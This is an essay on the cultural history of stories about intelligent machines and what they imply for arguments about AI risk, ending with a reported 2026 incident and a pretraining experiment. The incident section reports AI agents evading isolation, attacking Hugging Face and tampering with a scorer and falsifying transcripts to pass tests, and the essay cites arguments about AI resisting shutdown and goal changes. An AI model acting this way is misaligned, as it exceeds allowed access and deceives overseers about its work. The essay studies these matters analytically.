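All this evidence comes from Britain, the United States and English-language media. Cave and Dihal took the four pairs from English-language Western works, and Cave and colleagues warn against applying the survey results to the rest of the world.

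The Global AI Narratives project, which Dihal directed, was meant to fill the gap. The plan was to hold ten workshops, each in a different region outside the UK and North America, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives*. The project ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to *Imagining AI* (2023), a book of 25 chapters arranged by region, which Cave and Dihal edited.

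Some of the book's examples don't fit easily into the four pairs. Ho and Hoang (2024), in *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, mention the Italian comic strip *Ranxerox*, whose android hero stands for a political movement that rejected middle-class values and so isn't obviously either a hope or a fear about AI. They also mention "The Rooster Prince", a story by the Chinese writer Shuang Chimu in which the laws of robotics require robots to observe propriety.

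The best-known contrast is with Japan. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) notes that fiction there more often shows AI as a friend or tool, like the robot cat Doraemon, than as a Terminator. In remarks for the project's Tokyo workshop, the computer scientist Hironori Kasahara gave the example of Astro Boy, a robot from a manga that began in 1952. Dr Temma creates him to replace a son killed in a car accident. The premise is almost the same as in the modern version of the Descartes story, but Astro Boy becomes a popular hero, whereas the artificial child in that story ends up in the sea. Japanese engineers also try to make real companion robots express *kokoro*, or heart, according to Anthropology News. In the British survey, only 11% of respondents were excited by the idea of a perfect artificial friend.

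Friendly stories don't guarantee that the public will be optimistic about AI, however. Dihal argues on Orinoco Comms' *Research Comms Podcast* that such stories do affect attitudes, and that fears of AI taking jobs are much more limited in Japan. Toshie Takahashi has found young people in Japan significantly more accepting of AI in elder care than those in Britain or America, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. Yet the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes Japanese opinion in the 2025 AI Index as "strikingly pessimistic". People may like Doraemon and welcome a robot in a care home without expecting much good from AI in general.

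Stories also spread between countries, which makes it harder to test whether the four pairs are universal. A survey that found them in Tokyo today might be measuring Hollywood's influence. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States in 2022 and 2023 and found that the four countries largely shared the narratives of English-language popular culture, though India and Japan also had distinct ones. Ho and Hoang worry that Western stories will crowd out the rest.

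## What the history implies for the argument about AI risk

Some people take the long history of stories about intelligent machines as proof that AI risk (the possibility that advanced AI systems cause severe harm, including by escaping human control) is a modern version of an old myth. Others read the same stories as early warnings. Cave and Dihal have worried more that familiar stories make people worse at judging the technology they actually have.

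### How stories can distort the debate

Cave and Dihal set out this worry with colleagues in the report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The Royal Society published it on 11 December 2018, though the University of Cambridge gives the year as 2019. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 people, including AI researchers, literary scholars, journalists and politicians.

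The report argues that most people know little about how AI works, so they judge it by the applications they have used and the stories they have heard. But storytellers choose plots to hold an audience rather than to be accurate. Conflict does this better than a perfect world, which is dull, and film studios like to fund whatever resembles a past success. Films would therefore often feature murderous robots even if nobody was ever going to build one.

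The report warns about both false hopes and false fears. Inflated promises can create a bubble, and when it bursts the public may lose confidence in the whole field. False fears can lead governments to regulate things that need no regulation, or put people off technology that would help them. They can also draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased automated decisions and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. In the UK, many news outlets illustrated articles on AI safety with pictures of the Terminator.

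This account is plausible, but it rests on expert discussion, not on measurements of how stories affect people. In the report's case study of nuclear power, some workshop participants said that fear had partly helped, because it led people in the field to build safety into their working culture. The report accepts that even extreme fear can have this benefit. So showing that a fear is exaggerated is not enough to show that it does harm.

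### The argument from origins

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is much less even-handed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares", and lists Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator as updated forms of it. Hagy (2023), who reported on the manifesto for *Fortune*, took him to mean that people must get past this fear.

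Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026) summarises Andreessen's essay of the same name from four months earlier. Andreessen rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone. He argues that the fear comes from mythology, and that AI doesn't want anything because it is mathematics and code, not a living thing shaped by evolution.

Andreessen sneers at fears of AI, but he also argues that slowing it down would kill people, because he thinks it can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He cites nuclear power as a precedent. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States did not build them, which Andreessen blames on "bad ideas". If he is right, an inherited dread of technology has already deprived people of a great deal of clean energy.

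The claim about mythology is an argument from origins, since it discounts a belief because of where it came from. Spelled out, it needs something like these steps:

1. The fear that AI will cause severe harm comes from old stories.
2. The people who first told those stories knew nothing about AI.
3. A fear that comes from people who knew nothing about its object gives us no reason to expect harm.
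4. So we have no reason to expect severe harm from AI.

The second step is reasonable, since neither Hesiod nor Mary Shelley had seen a computer. The first is less certain, because hardly anyone in the British survey mentioned fiction when describing AI, although stories may influence people who don't mention them.

The bigger problem is that the conclusion follows only if the stories are the *sole* reason for the fear. The Greeks told of Icarus falling out of the sky long before anyone built an aircraft, but neither the story nor its age is evidence about whether aircraft are safe. Finding that out requires examining the wings and engines.

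The long history of fears about intelligent machines counts against a person whose only reason for fearing AI is *The Terminator*, but it doesn't rebut arguments that don't rely on stories. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that a system with almost any goal will be more likely to achieve it by staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal. Bostrom may be wrong, but the existence of older stories about intelligent machines can't show that he is.

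Andreessen's other reason, that AI doesn't want anything, is at least about the machines. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* gives a better version of it. The article argues that people overestimate the danger of a takeover because intelligence and dominance went together in primate evolution, but that intelligence is only an ability to pursue goals and does not supply them. This is a good reply to fears of something like Skynet, but a weaker one to Bostrom. His argument requires only that somebody has given the system a goal and that human interference would get in the way of it, so the system doesn't need a drive to dominate.

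If old stories discredit fears, they should discredit hopes too. Andreessen calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance that alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold. He also wants intelligence and energy to become "too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, the head of America's atomic energy agency, promised the same of nuclear power in 1954, and the Royal Society report cites his promise as hype that people still quoted against the industry decades later. In Cave and Dihal's chronology, the hopes for intelligent machines are older than most of the fears, so an argument from age should count against Andreessen's optimism before it counts against those fears.

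The argument also assumes that people have had much the same fear since antiquity. The 2018 essay doesn't support this, because Cave and Dihal say that attitudes changed, and the fear of revolt is only one or two centuries old. Prometheus is on Andreessen's list, but he stole fire, and no machine rebels in his story. Oppenheimer fits the list even less well, since the bomb he helped to build destroyed real cities.

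Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, applies the argument to both sides. She writes that artificial beings in stories from Talos to HAL 9000 either serve obediently or turn on their creators. She suggests that these inherited stories may explain why pessimists and enthusiasts alike treat human-level AI as inevitable and disagree only about whether it will bring extinction or flourishing. This is fairer than Andreessen's version, but it has the same gap. Both camps might think human-level AI is inevitable because they have watched AI improve.

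### Intelligence as a claim to rule

Cave's own explanation for the fear draws more on political history than on fiction. In *Intelligence*, an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, Cave (2017) argues that people have used intelligence as a "fig-leaf" for domination, so it is no wonder they fear super-smart robots. Cave (2020) gives the argument at more length in *The Problem with Intelligence*.

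The idea that greater intelligence gives a right to rule begins with Aristotle, who held that people with more reason are born to rule and others to be ruled. He ranked men above women on this scale, and humans above other animals. For most of the next two thousand years the idea had little influence, because Christian Europe valued piety more than intellect and kings claimed power by divine or inherited right. It came back when Europeans, needing to justify conquest and slavery, claimed that the people they conquered had inferior minds.

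In the nineteenth century, the English scientist Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", began trying to measure mental ability. American psychologists in the eugenics movement then persuaded the US Army to test 1.75 million recruits during the First World War. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races, and later admitted that his analysis was baseless.

Cave suggests that people who grow up with the idea that the clever are entitled to rule will expect a cleverer machine to rule them. He thinks this also helps explain the researcher Kate Crawford's observation that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from affluent white men, since they have the most to lose if something else turns out to be more intelligent. Cave does not offer survey evidence that these men are more afraid than other people.

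The fear he describes here is of machines that outrank people from the start, rather than of rebellious servants like those in Čapek's play. The 2018 essay's paradox conflates the two fears.

Even if Cave is right about where the fear comes from, it could still be justified. He writes that the eugenicists' use of intelligence does not discredit the whole science of measuring it. The same reasoning should apply to worries about superintelligence. The Cambridge Blog (2017) cites Cave's history as a reason to be wary of truly intelligent machines, although it presents "supersilly robots", which act on their own without enough intelligence to understand what people value, as the more immediate problem. But colonial history is weak evidence about machines, because the colonisers had human motives and their supposed intelligence was an excuse for conquest and not obviously its cause.

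Cave and Dihal have since written a short open-access book for Cambridge University Press on what they call the origin myths of AI. Cave discusses it in *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot. The podcast's page mistakenly gives the book's title as *Imagining AI*, which is the title of their earlier collection.

The founders of AI could have called their field "automata studies" in the mid-1950s. In the new book, Cave suggests that "artificial intelligence" stuck because both words already carried a mythology of power. "Artificial" recalled the hope, which Francis Bacon expressed in Christian terms, that human arts could recreate paradise on earth, and "intelligence" was by then a fashionable tool for ranking people. Cave still says that stories about intelligent machines go back at least 3,000 years, but he adds that the mythology mostly evolved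 in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. That later dating fits the history of the fear of machine revolt much better than the 2018 title does.

### An incident from 2026

One can discuss all these origins without looking at any AI systems. In 2018, looking at them did not seem very urgent. The Royal Society report said that most stories dealt either with a very small part of AI research or with things "decades if not centuries away", and that human-like AI might not be possible at all.

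Less than eight years later, AI agents from OpenAI, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

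The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool or tamper with the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Nothing in METR's findings suggests a revolt, though the findings are incomplete because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they call "often-unreliable", to get through the transcripts.

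The Royal Society report was right that humanoid robots are a misleading picture of AI, since software without bodies did all of this. But its timescale has held up badly, as hundreds of machines cooperating against their instructions would have sounded like science fiction in 2018.

The incident also poses a problem for Rehak (2025). *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* suggests that talk of human-level AI may owe something to business motives and science fiction, and argues that AI systems are tools that pursue goals set from outside and cannot manipulate anyone strategically. People did set the goal here, but the agents still broke the rules. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, because they believed the scorer would read them. A philosopher may deny that this was real deception, but Hugging Face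 still had to deal with a break-in.

### Thought experiments and fictional evidence

Lucian's tale of the pestle matches this incident better than any story of revolt. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the modern version, "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient but cannot fully have both. Cave and Dihal described the same paradox 58 years later.

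Sarah Dillon, one of the leaders of the AI Narratives project, would probably approve of Wiener's method. In the University of Cambridge article, she describes science fiction as "thought experiments" about the future of AI and as "an important dataset". Mayor reads the Greek myths in a similar way.

"Thought experiment" seems to me a better description of these stories than "dataset". Lucian's readers don't have to believe in the spell to see that a tireless servant with an endless order to fetch water will cause a flood if the master can't cancel the order. As a dataset, fiction records only what people have imagined. Dihal gives a good example of readers forgetting this. A 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device and which, as she points out, would leave him with no story if they worked perfectly.

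Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, rejects fiction as evidence even when it supports his view. In a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, he pointed out that an author decides how a story ends, so the ending is not an observation of anything. People who insist that AI will be nothing like *The Terminator* make the same mistake, because they are still reasoning from the film. His objection also applies to Lucian's pestle. Lucian deserves no credit for predicting the Hugging Face incident, because there are so many stories about artificial servants that one of them was bound to resemble it.

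In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), the political scientist Isabella Hermann is wary of taking such stories literally. She reads the AI in science fiction largely as a metaphor for human concerns. *R.U.R.*, for instance, makes good sense as a play about employers and workers, and on that reading it isn't a forecast about machines.

### Stories as training data

Stories could still affect how machines behave if the machines learn from them. Dillon raised this possibility in 2018, when she said more diverse stories could feed into the language and data behind AI systems. Large language models learn from vast collections of text, which include science fiction as well as research papers about how AI might deceive people.

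Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect by training four language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, and only the text about AI differed:

- One model learned from ordinary web text.
- For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000.
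- The remaining two had ordinary web text plus about 1% of synthetic documents. In one case the documents showed AI systems misbehaving, and in the other they showed them behaving well.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots. Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between two actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly make the successor loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would carry over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, meaning those that go against what the developers intended.

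| Text about AI in training | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices in both sets, which is the best evidence here that existing text about AI has a bad influence. Adding more stories of bad behaviour had surprisingly little effect, and none in the held-back scenarios. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

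Developers normally train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still made fewer misaligned choices than the model with ordinary text (9% against 34%). Oddly, the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

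These models were far weaker than the leading ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from breaking into a company. The filter also removed fiction and non-fiction together, so the experiment can't show whether stories about machines like HAL 9000 had a worse influence than AI safety research, or isolate the influence of ancient stories such as Homer's.

If the effect holds in larger models, the fear's origin in stories becomes a reason to take it seriously, contrary to Andreessen's argument, because the stories could help make it partly true. Preventing this would not require people to stop telling stories about dangerous AI, because many of the documents that improved the models' behaviour describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and then decides against it.
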